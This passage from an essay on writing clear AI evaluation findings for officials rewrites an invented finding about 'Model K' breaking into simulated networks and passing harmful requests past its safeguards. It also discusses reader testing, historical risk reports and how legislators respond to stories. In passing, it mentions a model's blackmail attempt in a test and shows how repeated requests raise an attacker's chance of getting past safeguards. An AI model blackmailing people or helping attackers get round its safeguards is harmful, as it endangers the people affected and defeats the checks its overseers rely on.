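A test with ten readers has only a 40% chance of revealing a mistake that 5% of readers would make. If all ten read the report correctly, that is good evidence against common misreadings but weak evidence against rare ones.

The writers also have to act on what outside readers tell them. WASH-1400's many outside readers found the problem with "fatalities". Lewis and colleagues called the failure to respond "egregious" and described part of the commission's staff as having at worst a "siege mentality" after years of criticism, some of it irrational.

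### One finding, rewritten

Model K and all the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer's summary contains this finding:

> Rigorous testing confirms that Model K has expert-level hacking ability. However, our robust safeguards mean that it is unlikely to cause serious harm.

A better version could read:

> This finding is for officials deciding whether hospitals should install security updates before we release Model K on 1 March. With its safeguards switched off, Model K broke into a simulated company network without active defenders in 12 of 40 attempts (30%, plausible range 18–45%). Last year's model succeeded in 4 of 40. We did not test human experts or defended networks. With the safeguards on, testers got useful help with 3 of 200 harmful requests. We think it unlikely (5–20%) that anyone will use Model K to cause more than £10 million of damage to British hospitals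 within a year of release. That range is the judgement of six of our staff, not a test result. We would raise it if Model K broke into a defended network, which we will test by 15 February.

| Original wording | What a reader could wrongly conclude | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No decision named | The finding concerns nobody in particular | Names the decision and its deadline |
| "Rigorous testing confirms" | Tests have settled everything that follows | Gives the number of attempts and the margin of error |
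| "Expert-level hacking ability" | The model can do whatever a human expert can | Describes the one task, and admits that no experts took the test |
| "Robust safeguards" | The safeguards stop nearly everything | Gives the failures as a count |
| "Mean that it is unlikely" | The developer has measured how rare the harm will be | Gives a range and says whose judgement it is |
| "Serious harm" | Anything from a stolen password to mass deaths | States the amount, the victims and the period |
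| Nothing about new evidence | The conclusion is final | Names the test that could change it, and the date |

The new version is about six times as long, but most people could read it in 40 seconds, which is within Wei's minute. It also keeps the most important conditions in the same sentence as the result, so a journalist who quotes only "With its safeguards switched off, Model K broke into a simulated company network" will still give readers the right idea. Conditions in a separate sentence would be easier to drop, just as GAO lost a "could" when it shortened its own findings about chatbots.

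Some readers would still find three failures in 200 reassuring and overlook that an attacker can keep trying. If each harmful request has an independent 1.5% chance of getting useful help, someone who makes 100 requests has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing the report on outside readers might reveal this mistake, and the developer could then add a sentence about persistent attackers.

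### Do interests matter more than wording?

This effort may be wasted if officials read reports to support views they already hold rather than to learn. Senators will look for the alarming number if they want to regulate AI and for the caveat if they don't. Better wording can't stop them, but it makes selective quotation easier to expose, because an opponent can point to the rest of the sentence.

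Interests can't explain all misreadings, though. In the experiments on probability words, the researchers randomly chose which readers saw numbers in the sentence, so the groups' opinions should have been similar on average. The group that saw numbers still understood the statements better. But those readers were members of the public with little to gain from either answer, and the effect could well be smaller for a minister who has already announced a policy.

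The objection is more convincing when applied to writers. Reviewers had already told the Atomic Energy Commission and its successor that "early fatalities" was more accurate than "fatalities". The British government had the JIC's warnings when it published the dossier. A developer that benefits from a vague sentence probably won't rewrite it to satisfy a checklist, so it matters that outsiders can also use STREAM to grade reports. A legislature could also require developers to report certain facts, such as the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards, without having to judge their prose.

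The history of WASH-1400 is fairly encouraging. After an elected politician questioned the study's summary, the commission that had praised the study in 1975 publicly disowned the summary. But that politician chaired a congressional committee, and the correction also took a year of work by a group of specialists and a commission willing to accept criticism.

Writers also compete for officials' attention. In a field experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information, and stories were about as effective at getting legislators to engage with the material. The experiment did not measure how well legislators understood it. A story about one model's blackmail attempt could attract more readers than a table of rates but leave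 them with a worse idea of how often models attempt blackmail. To hold readers' attention without confusing them, a writer can tell the story of the test itself, including who set it up and how often the model did something else.

Researchers could test the advice directly by giving officials different versions of the same AI evaluation and asking what they concluded. Neither Wei's talk nor Stanford HAI's brief mentions such an experiment, and both rest on experience and argument. If half of officials understood the original finding about Model K and 70% understood the new version, about 93 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. Researchers could also ask participants beforehand whether they favour stricter rules for AI. If the new version helped only those without a firm opinion, that would be good evidence for the objection.
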